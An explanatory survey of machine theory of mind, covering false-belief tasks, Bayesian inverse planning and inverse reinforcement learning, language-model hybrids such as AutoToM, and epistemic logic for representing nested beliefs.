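# Machine theory of mind: how AI systems represent and reason about other agents' beliefs, goals and emotions

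## What does it mean for a machine to have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, goals and emotions, to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Machine theory of mind is the same ability in an artificial system, such as a robot that works out which tool a colleague is reaching for or a chatbot that notices that a user has misunderstood an instruction. Researchers in human-computer interaction have pursued it for many years. Their premise, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that a computer with some theory of mind will be better at predicting people's reactions and adapting to them. Researchers still disagree about what the ability consists of. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a theory of mind workshop, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientists and engineers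 over this question and over whether the causal basis of theory of mind in living creatures matters for artificial ones.

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in a paper that asked whether the chimpanzee has one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short films of a man in a cage failing to get some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. In a later series she saw a man shivering beside a dead heater, and picked a burning paper wick over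 an unlit one and a burnt-out one.

Premack and Woodruff saw that such scores have more than one explanation. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she herself would do in the man's place. To test the second explanation, they filmed the banana problems with two actors: her favourite trainer, Keith, and an acquaintance they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. Sarah chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight. She chose it for Bill only twice out of eight, otherwise choosing pictures of failure, such as Bill on the floor under a heap of cement blocks. If she had only been imagining herself in the cage, the actor should have made no difference. Evidence that she attributed different knowledge to different people was harder to get, as a comparison between an adult and a four-year-old girl gave the same result for both. Two decades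 later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question. Call (2001) argued that chimpanzees know more about what others can see than simple cue-learning would explain, without necessarily understanding mental states.

### The false-belief task

Sarah's tests had a weakness that matters just as much for machines. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts the argument, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others put to Premack and Woodruff at the time. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person is searching for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the person will look in the basket without considering what the person believes. Predictions based on a person's beliefs match predictions based on the facts unless the person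 is wrong about the facts, which is why a false belief is the test case.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a task for children in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) produced the simpler version that became standard, the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back, where it really is, and where it was at the start. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that the last two are control questions, which guard against a child getting the belief question right by luck. Four-year-olds tend to answer that Sally will look in the basket, while younger children tend to point to the box, where the marble is.

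Bloom and German gave two reasons not to read too much into the result. First, the task tests other abilities as well as theory of mind. The child must follow a story, remember two locations and resist choosing the object's real one. Three-year-olds also fail a "false photograph" task, which involves no beliefs. Somebody photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. (Older autistic children pass this task but fail the Sally-Anne task, which suggests that their difficulty does concern belief.) Second, theory of mind includes more than understanding false beliefs. For example, two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) go further and argue that infants in their second year already attribute false beliefs, based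 on tasks that record spontaneous responses instead of answers to questions.

Bloom and German concluded that passing a false-belief task would be informative, though researchers can learn little from a failure. Passing now seems less informative than they thought. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that a creature could pass many false-belief tasks with simpler representations that track beliefs, within limits, without representing them as such. A machine might also pass by a trick. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would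 pass, but researchers would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or children.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions

The Sally-Anne story contains all the mental states that matter here. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. A goal, which psychologists often call a desire, is a state of affairs the agent wants, such as Sally having her marble. An intention is a course of action the agent has settled on, such as Sally's plan to look in the basket. An emotion follows from what psychologists call appraisal, the agent's evaluation of an event against its goals and expectations. When Sally finds the basket empty, she is surprised and annoyed.

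These states produce behaviour only in combination. Sally goes to the basket because she believes the marble is there and wants it; if she wanted to avoid it, the same belief would keep her away. This makes it hard to infer mental states from behaviour, since many pairs of belief and goal would lead to the same action.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and the order of a belief is how deeply it is nested. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order, and Anne needs that thought to play a trick on Sally. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four levels, beyond which people become uncomfortable.

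### Three standards

A machine that answers "the basket" is correct, but whether it has a theory of mind depends on which of at least three standards researchers apply.

The least demanding standard is a prediction standard, which requires only that the machine predict what people will do, by whatever method. It derives from Dennett's intentional stance. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes this stance as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett was describing the system being predicted, but his indifference to internal workings extends easily to the system making the predictions. Anyone can apply the prediction standard without examining how the machine works, but a machine that has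 predicted well so far may have relied on a shortcut that fails in the next case.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A system must have a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and use it both to predict actions and to infer mental states from actions. The model must be coherent, combining costs, beliefs and desires in a systematic way. It must be abstract, working the same way across situations that differ only on the surface. It must also be consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action are ones from which it would have predicted that action. One test of abstractness used two stories with the same structure. In one, a man chooses between a box of fruit beside him and a basket about fifty steps away; in the other, he chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that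 starts in ninety. A system with an abstract model should treat the two choices alike. GPT-4o did so only weakly, though the version tested dates from May 2024 and newer models have long since overtaken it.

Some researchers apply a human-process standard, which requires a machine to reach its conclusions the way people do. Muchovej and colleagues do not, because it does not matter to them whether the model resembles a human one. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with arithmetic. A program with a lookup table may give the same products as a person who multiplies, which is enough for some purposes, but it has not learned to multiply. They think much of the disagreement over language models comes from ambiguity about which standard is meant, because most positive findings concern matching answers while most negative ones concern the computation behind them.

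The human-process standard is hard to apply because psychologists have not settled what the human process is. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes the main theories. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of other minds and test it against experience. According to simulation theory, people run their own reasoning using the other person's beliefs and desires. This is close to the possibility that Premack and Woodruff tried to exclude in Sarah's case. Modular theories propose a specialised mechanism in the brain. If simulation theory is right, a machine could think about people as people do without holding an explicit theory of them.

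Which standard to apply depends on the purpose. Prediction is enough for a delivery robot that only has to avoid pedestrians on one familiar street. If the robot has to work in an unfamiliar city, there is reason to want a causal model, because such a model should carry over to untested cases. Whether the machine reasons as people do matters most to psychologists who want to use it as a model of the mind.

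None of these standards requires consciousness. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that some computers are intentional systems in Dennett's sense whether or not any computer can be conscious. The other two standards concern computation, not experience. The standards don't require sympathy either. A swindler needs to understand what the victim believes and wants, and Sarah understood Bill's predicament but did not pick the pictures in which he escaped it.

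### A formal definition

Cuzzolin thinks that the field has been "shooting in the dark" because it built systems before defining what they were supposed to do. His definition starts with an observer who watches an agent *a* in an environment *e*. Let A be the set of possible agents, E the set of possible environments, M the set of possible models, and O the set of possible "insights", his word for what a theory of mind produces: an agent's intention, its likely next decision, its emotional state and so on. Machine theory of mind is then the problem of learning a mapping

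f : A × E → M

which takes an agent in its surroundings to a model *m* of that agent. The model is itself a mapping

m : E → O

from an environment, as the observer perceives it, to insights about the agent. A household robot that has watched Maria for a month has acquired, through *f*, a model of Maria. When it sees her staring into an empty coffee tin, *m* returns the insights that she wants coffee, thought there was some left, and will probably go out for more. In a second version of the definition, *f* depends only on the class of agent, which may be as broad as "strangers" or as narrow as one familiar person, and the surroundings enter only through *m*. The observer revises *f* at intervals as it gains experience.

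This definition is so general that a table pairing scenes with answers would satisfy it, since it doesn't require the insights to be causally connected. Cuzzolin leaves further requirements to eight principles, which he draws from psychology, neuroscience and AI. The system should keep learning throughout its life, from both observation and interaction. It should start from a simulation of itself when it knows nothing about the other agent, and combine simulation with hypothesis testing. It should seek evidence when a case is ambiguous, as a person might ask a friend who is tapping on the table whether something is wrong. It should also handle higher-order beliefs, produce many kinds of insight and represent its own uncertainty. Cuzzolin finds in his review that existing systems mostly fall short of these principles, and that few outside reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward)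 attempt lifelong learning. Several of the principles describe how people come to understand each other, so the full proposal leans towards the human-process standard, though a machine might be able to reach the same insights another way.

### Earlier work in AI

AI researchers worked on parts of the problem long before they called it theory of mind. From the late 1970s, work on plan recognition produced programs that compared a person's actions with known plans. Such a program might infer that someone who fills a kettle and takes down a cup is probably making tea. User modelling applied a similar idea to the person using the computer, so that a help system could explain a command differently to novices and experts.

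In a belief-desire-intention agent, the programmer gives the machine explicit beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, and a procedure for updating the beliefs and using them to choose among the desires and intentions. Mao and colleagues describe such models as a simplified emulation of the human mind, and programmers can write them in dedicated languages such as Jack, Jadex and 2APL. Such an agent does not yet have beliefs about the beliefs of others. It acquires a theory of mind when it uses the same structure as a template for someone else's mind, and Cuzzolin notes that one form of theory-theory amounts to choosing such a template.

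### The technical vocabulary

Later methods rely less on hand-written rules and more on probability and learning. The basic tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should shift an estimate. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *d*,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand and P(d | h) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Sally peeked through the door and saw Anne move the marble. If she peeked, she will go to the box nine times in ten; if she did not, one time in ten. She goes to the box. The chance that she peeked and went there is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that she did not peek and went there anyway is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that she peeked therefore rises from 20 per cent to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent.

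The calculation requires a model of how Sally chooses, and researchers usually use a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent and is used to represent its goals. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the grid worlds that Mao and colleagues describe, each cell is a state and an action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right. Reaching an object may bring a reward, and each step may bring a small penalty. The agent's habits of behaviour are represented by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is the one that collects the most reward over time.

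An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process always knows which state it is in, so it can never hold a false belief about where things are. In a partially observable one, the agent receives only observations, such as the part of the room in view. It assigns a probability to every state the world might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. In this literature, "belief" means these probabilities. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally still assigns a high probability to the marble being in the basket because she didn't see Anne move it. An observer who is unsure what Sally saw assigns probabilities to the different beliefs she might hold.

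A language model has no such quantities built into its design. It is a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers that engineers train to predict text. Given the Sally-Anne story, the network computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses the last layer to calculate a probability for each possible next word. If the network represents Sally's belief at all, it does so somewhere in these activations, and researchers have to look for it there.

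## How can a machine infer goals and beliefs from what someone does?

The main formal method is inverse planning, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make an observed action sensible. Ordinary planning works out how to reach a goal, as a navigation app finds a route to an address. Inverse planning works backwards, for example from part of a route to the traveller's probable destination. The observer lists the goals the person might have, calculates how a fairly competent person would act under each, and uses Bayes' rule to assess how well each goal explains the action.

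The person has to be only fairly competent because people do not always take the best action, and one odd step should not rule a goal out. Researchers therefore often assume a softmax policy:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

Here *a* is the action, *s* the state and *g* the goal. Q(s, a, g) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the person can expect if she takes it and then does her best to reach *g*. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as it grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. After a series of actions, the probability of each goal is

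P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a woman steps out of her office. There is a café three blocks to the left and a library three blocks to the right, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. She loses one point for each block she walks. If she wants the café, setting off to the left has a value of -3, while setting off to the right has a value of -5, because she walks one block the wrong way and four back. With β at 1, someone who wants the café goes left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or 0.88, and someone who wants the library goes left with probability 0.12. Seeing her walk one block to the left therefore raises the observer's probability that she wants the café from 0.5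 to 0.88, and a second block raises it to 0.98. With β at 0.25, someone who wants the café goes left with probability only 0.62, and two blocks raise the observer's probability to just 0.73. The same walk is weaker evidence if the observer expects her to wander.

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed this approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as a theory of how people understand one another. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that the predictions of such models closely match human inferences. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) caution in *MMToM-QA* that the evidence comes from simple domains.

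### When the person may be mistaken

So far the observer has assumed that the woman knows where both places are. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent chance that she has the map reversed and believes that the café is on the right and the library on the left. Her goal alone no longer predicts her direction, so the observer has to consider every combination of goal and belief. With β at 1, one block to the left gives these results:

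| Goal and belief | Probability before | Probability of going left | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café, correct map | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.705 |
| Café, reversed map | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| Library, correct map | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.095 |
| Library, reversed map | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.176 |

The two café rows add up to 0.73, down from 0.88, so the observer has learned something about her goal. But the observer has learned nothing about her belief, because the probability of a reversed map is still 20 per cent. If the observer already knows her goal, for example because she is carrying books that she has to return to the library, only the bottom two rows remain. Seeing her walk the same block to the left then raises the probability of a reversed map from 20 to 65 per cent.

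Watching her walk further would still leave doubt about her goal, because a woman who wants the café and has the correct map takes the same route as one who wants the library and has the map reversed. The probability that she wants the café therefore cannot pass 80 per cent until something distinguishes the two cases, such as her reaching the café door and turning back.

In a 2017 study described by Mao and colleagues, Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested this kind of joint inference with food trucks. People and computer models received an overhead view of a figure walking to lunch on a campus. Two parking spots in opposite corners each held a different truck or none, and the figure could see only part of the campus at a time. From a single path, the observers had to infer how much the figure wanted each truck and where it had believed the trucks were. The model treated the figure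 as a near-rational planner in a partially observable Markov decision process, so the figure's beliefs depended on what it could see.

A single path can reveal a lot about what someone wants and believes. Suppose three food trucks visit a campus and a student can see the noodle truck in the near spot. She walks past it until she can see the far spot, finds a taco truck there, and goes back for noodles. The best explanation is that she likes the third truck most, thought it might be in the far spot, and prefers noodles to tacos. She never reached her favourite, so an observer who considered only where she ended up would wrongly conclude that noodles were her first choice. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model lets an observer infer a person's beliefs in two directions, forwards from what she has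 seen and backwards from what she does.

Even infants can infer what someone wants from watching them search. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with children of 12 to 18 months. The children watched an adult write with a marker, which then fell off the table without the adult seeing it. When the adult began to search, the children pointed to the marker or fetched it, and ignored other objects.

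### Inferring a whole reward function

The walker example used a list of two goals, but inverse reinforcement learning searches for a complete reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state. A machine that infers what a driver values, such as a short journey and no collisions, could drive in another city or drive better than the person it watched, whereas one that only copies the driver learns to turn at a particular corner. Assistance games rely on the same kind of inference, because the machine must work out the goal of the person it helps.

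Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring a person's reward function from their behavior in 2000. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), these algorithms looked for the reward function under which the person's observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers later moved to a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, which assumes that people's choices follow a softmax rule.

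Researchers knew from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Some of it comes from watching a person in too few settings, and watching her in more could remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann identified another kind, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the person is. More observation may not remove this ambiguity.

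Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and errors. A pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so R can be anything.

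All of the following pairs, for instance, fit a woman who walks to the café:

- She likes the café and plans well.
- She detests the café and plans so perversely that she always does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing, and her planner sends her left regardless.
- She gets a reward for each movement that she in fact makes, and never looks further ahead than the next one.

Most of the paper argues that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as a scientist would, does not rule out the three silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A little extra code can calculate the policy from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs on the list need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation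 can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the sensible pair into the one in which she detests the café. This adds almost nothing to the program, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, the other would be nearly as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue and conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. A sensible explanation has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle which choices count as errors, and people disagree about that across cultures, within a culture, and sometimes with their own earlier judgement. The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language,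 since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The ambiguity matters once a machine acts on what it has inferred. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, show that for every policy the machine might follow, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the worst possible. The machine cannot rule out that reward function through observation unless it makes assumptions about the planner.

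### Assumptions about how people plan

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions not learned from observation alone. Their theorem still allows an observer to make progress in inferring goals by assuming something about how goals lead to actions, but in practice the result depends on whether that assumption is a good one.

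A softmax policy is already such an assumption. With β above zero, actions that serve a goal are more likely than actions that hinder it, which rules out the woman who detests the café and walks to it anyway. But the policy treats mistakes as random noise, and real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a man means to go to bed early but stays up late every night. A softmax observer could attribute one late night to noise, but after thirty it would conclude that he wants to stay up. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed such cases in 2015 by inferring a person's preferences and biases together. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, a pull towards immediate rewards that makes people abandon their plans.

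Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a more general limitation, that planning takes effort. The person in their model searches ahead until a randomly drawn budget runs out, sets off towards the most promising situation she has found, and searches again when this partial plan ends or something unexpected happens. While searching, she considers a possible next state *s* with probability proportional to exp(-f / γ), where *f* is the estimated total cost of a plan through *s* and γ sets the amount of noise in the search. This has the same form as the softmax policy, but the randomness affects what she considers while planning. She carries out the resulting plan faithfully, even if it is a bad one.

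The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the person does next. It extends a plan only when the person has gone past its end. This takes much less computation than the standard approach, which has to solve the planning problem completely for every possible goal before it can interpret the person's first step.

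One test used a maze in which an agent wants one of three gems and needs keys to open doors. In one run, the agent picks up a key, heads off, finds that it needs another and turns back. Even after the agent had turned back, the softmax model still rated the wrong gem as most likely, because it treats undoing a step as fairly likely noise. The planning model shifted to the right gem, as people did. Over ten such paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the planning model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a pilot study, and only eight people took part.

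The method was also fast, averaging 0.86 seconds per step in the maze, against 154 for the standard approach. After seeing a quarter of the path, it named the right gem 74 per cent of the time, while the standard approach did no better than chance because its planning calculation had not finished. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the same planning model had generated the inefficient paths. On paths from five real people, with three-quarters of the path visible, it was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a task about stacking lettered blocks into words. When the block-stacking agents planned with a cruder rule of thumb than the method assumed, its accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 43.

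Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect that fall, since the inference is only as good as the assumed planner. The agreement with human judgements suggests that people make a similar assumption about each other, though it doesn't prove that the planner is correct. That makes the assumption a reasonable starting point for a machine that has to understand people.

### Combining inverse planning with language models

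In all these systems, a researcher has to write down the possible goals and beliefs, and the rules of the environment. This is feasible for a maze with three gems but not for an ordinary kitchen or a written story. Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to supply some of these, while keeping the structure of inverse planning.

Jin and colleagues built a system called BIP-ALM, short for Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models. They tested it on 600 questions about simulated people looking for things at home, using both video and text. In one example, Emily passes a wine glass on the kitchen table without picking it up, opens and closes a cabinet, and walks on. The system must judge whether she was more likely trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. BIP-ALM converts the video and text into symbolic statements such as In(apple, fridge), and takes its two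 hypotheses from the answer options. A small language model, further trained on simulated household activity, then estimates how probable each of Emily's actions would be under each hypothesis. The system combines these estimates by Bayes' rule and finds the cupcake more likely, because someone who wanted the glass would probably have taken it.

BIP-ALM answered 76.7 per cent of the questions correctly, while people answered 93.0 per cent of a sample correctly. GPT-4V, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 44.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. When a person opened a container and closed it again without taking anything, GPT-4V identified the goal correctly in only 4 per cent of cases. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated only the things inside as possible goals. BIP-ALM, which used a language model far smaller than GPT-4, was right on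 72 per cent of these questions. BIP-ALM had trouble when the video left out part of the scene and when the answer depended on the direction in which a person was heading.

BIP-ALM still needs a researcher to decide which mental states matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that decision too. Given a story and a question, their system uses a language model to propose a minimal set of mental states, suggest a few possible values for each, and estimate the probabilities that connect them. Bayesian inference then combines these probabilities into an answer. To decide whether its current model M is good enough, AutoToM computes

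U = -H - α × |M|

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, |M| is the number of mental states in the model, and α is a small penalty for each. If U is too low, AutoToM adds another mental state or looks further back in the story. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them. The initial model included only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and put the probability that she thinks they are fresh at 0.50. AutoToM then added her goal and her action, since arranging the roses for a customer is evidence that she thinks they are fine.

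AutoToM used GPT-4o as its language model and averaged 80.9 per cent across five sets of test questions, against 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. When Zhang and colleagues specified the mental states by hand, the average was only slightly higher, at 82.7. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on Jin and colleagues' household questions, where accuracy rose from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent, and smallest on short stories like Kavya's, where it rose from 82.4 to 86.9. BIP-ALM, which was built for the household questions, did a little better than AutoToM on them but scored only 33.9 per cent on a test about interactions between several people, where AutoToM scored 81.4. AutoToM's flexibility requires many calls to the language model for each question. It limits this by discarding improbable hypotheses early; without that step, it used 53 per cent more text and was no more accurate.

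Kim and colleagues gave the language model a still larger role in a method they call thought-tracing. The method follows a story one event at a time and maintains four hypotheses, written in ordinary English, about a character's thoughts. At each event, the language model infers what the character perceived and updates the hypotheses. If the character acts, the model also rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The method drops hypotheses with low ratings and duplicates those with high ones. This resembles Bayesian inference but omits some of the terms needed to weight the hypotheses properly.

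With thought-tracing, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent on reworded stories in the style of the Sally-Anne task. Telling it to reason step by step instead raised the score to 67.0. On a text version of the household questions, thought-tracing raised its score from 56.5 to 60.0, or to 69.0 when it also reasoned step by step. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 47.0 to 44.0 on the household questions when it used thought-tracing alone, although Kim and colleagues write that the method improved every model on every test. OpenAI's o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, reached 76.5 per cent on those questions without any such method. Later systems may therefore gain less from thought-tracing than GPT-4o did.

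Kim and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On the reworded stories, GPT-4o's score fell by 4.2 points without the ratings and by 16.2 without the step that works out what the character perceived, so most of the benefit there came from keeping track of what the character could see. The language models' hypotheses were sometimes wrong. If a character kept coming across an object and leaving it where it was, the language models often output the hypothesis that the character was looking for that object. An explicit model of a rational agent would imply the opposite, because someone who wanted the object would have picked it up.

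## How can a machine represent beliefs about other beliefs?

The methods described so far infer what a person wants and what she thinks about the world, but not what she thinks about other people's thoughts. This matters once people can help, compete with or deceive each other. For example, if Anne tries to trick Sally, Sally can avoid the trick only by considering what Anne expects her to think.

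Researchers use three main formalisms for nested beliefs, which are beliefs about other beliefs. Epistemic logic represents who believes what about whom, to any depth but without probabilities. Interactive POMDPs add probabilities and goals so an agent can choose its actions, but they require a lot of computation. Level-k models represent only how many steps ahead a player reasons, which makes them easy to compare with human behaviour.

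### Possible worlds

Epistemic logic, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in a book of 1962, describes an agent's state of mind by the situations that the agent considers possible. A model consists of a set of possible worlds, a list of the basic facts that hold in each, and an accessibility relation Rᵢ for each agent *i*. The relation links each world to the worlds that *i* would consider possible there. One of the worlds is the actual one. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible:

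Bᵢφ is true in world *w* if φ is true in every world *v* such that w Rᵢ v

Here φ is any statement and Bᵢφ means "*i* believes φ". Since φ can be about a belief, the definition also covers beliefs about beliefs. To find out whether Anne believes that Sally believes φ, a program starts at the actual world, follows Anne's links, then follows Sally's links from each world it reaches, and checks whether φ is true in every world where it ends up.

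The knowledge operator Kᵢ works the same way, except that every world must be accessible from itself, so nobody can know something false. If Anne knows that Bob knows it is raining, then Anne knows it too. But Anne can believe that Bob believes it is raining and still think he is wrong. Bolander points out in *Seeing is Believing* that an agent that assumes everyone shares its own beliefs can never attribute a false belief to anyone. Such an agent would say that Sally will look in the box.

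A statement can be known to everyone without being common knowledge, and a number puzzle in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* by Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) makes the difference clear. Anne and Bob each get a number from 0 to 5. Both know that the numbers are consecutive, but each sees only their own. Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. Five worlds matter, written here with Anne's number first:

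(5, 4) – (3, 4) – (3, 2) – (1, 2) – (1, 0)

Bob cannot tell the first world from the second, or the third from the fourth. Anne cannot tell the second from the third, or the fourth from the fifth. Both know that Anne does not have 1, since Bob can work out that she has 3 or 5. But Anne thinks Bob might have 2, in which case he would think she might have 1. So Anne does not know that Bob knows she does not have 1. A statement is common knowledge only if it is true in every world that can be reached from the actual one by any chain of links, whether Anne's, Bob's or a mix of both. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

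A public announcement creates common knowledge by removing worlds. Suppose someone tells both players that Bob does not know Anne's number. This removes (1, 0), because Bob would know her number if he had 0. Anne then announces that she does not know Bob's number. If she had 5, she would know that he had 4, and if she had 1, she would now know that he had 2, so her announcement removes those worlds too. Anne has 3 in both of the remaining worlds, so her number is now common knowledge, although nobody has mentioned a number.

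### The Sally-Anne story, world by world

Dynamic epistemic logic extends this idea to events that only some people notice. An event has a precondition, which must hold for it to happen, and a postcondition, which it makes true. Accessibility relations link each event to the events an agent thinks may be happening. If Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, Sally's relation links the move to an event in which nothing happens.

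To update the model, the observer pairs every world *w* with every event *e* whose precondition holds there. Each pair becomes a world in the new model, with its facts changed according to the postcondition. The new links follow one rule:

(w, e) R′ᵢ (v, f) if w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f

where Qᵢ is agent *i*'s relation between events. In words, an agent considers a new world possible if it considered the old world possible and thinks the event may have happened.

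Bolander applies this to the Sally-Anne story as follows:

| Step | Actual world | What Anne considers possible | What Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sally present, holding the marble | The actual world | The actual world |
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Sally present, marble in basket | The actual world | The actual world |
| Sally leaves | Sally absent, marble in basket | The actual world | The actual world |
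| Anne moves the marble | Sally absent, marble in box | The actual world | Sally absent, marble in basket |
| Sally returns | Sally present, marble in box | The actual world | Sally present, marble in basket |

The model has a single world until Anne moves the marble. It represents her action as two possible events, the marble being moved and nothing happening, so the one world becomes two. From the actual world, Anne's link leads back to that world, while Sally's leads to the world in which the marble is still in the basket. From this second world, both links lead back to it. Following Sally's link from the actual world gives the answer to the test, that she thinks the marble is in the basket. Following Sally's link and then Anne's gives a second-order answer, that Sally thinks Anne thinks so too. Questions of any higher order can be answered by following more links between the same two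 worlds.

Bolander shows a flaw in this version by deleting the step in which Sally leaves. She now watches Anne move the marble, yet she still ends up with a false belief in the model, because the description of Anne's action already includes the assumption that Sally does not notice. The person who wrote that description had already done the reasoning that the child is supposed to do. Bolander fixes this by making the links between events depend on the situation. He adds facts of the form "Sally sees Anne", and anyone who sees the person acting notices the action, while everyone else thinks that nothing happened. A programmer can then describe any physical action by naming who does it and what it changes. Without these conditional links, an action among *n* agents may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events instead of two, or 513 for ten agents. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models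 (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a complete set of axioms for a logic with such links.

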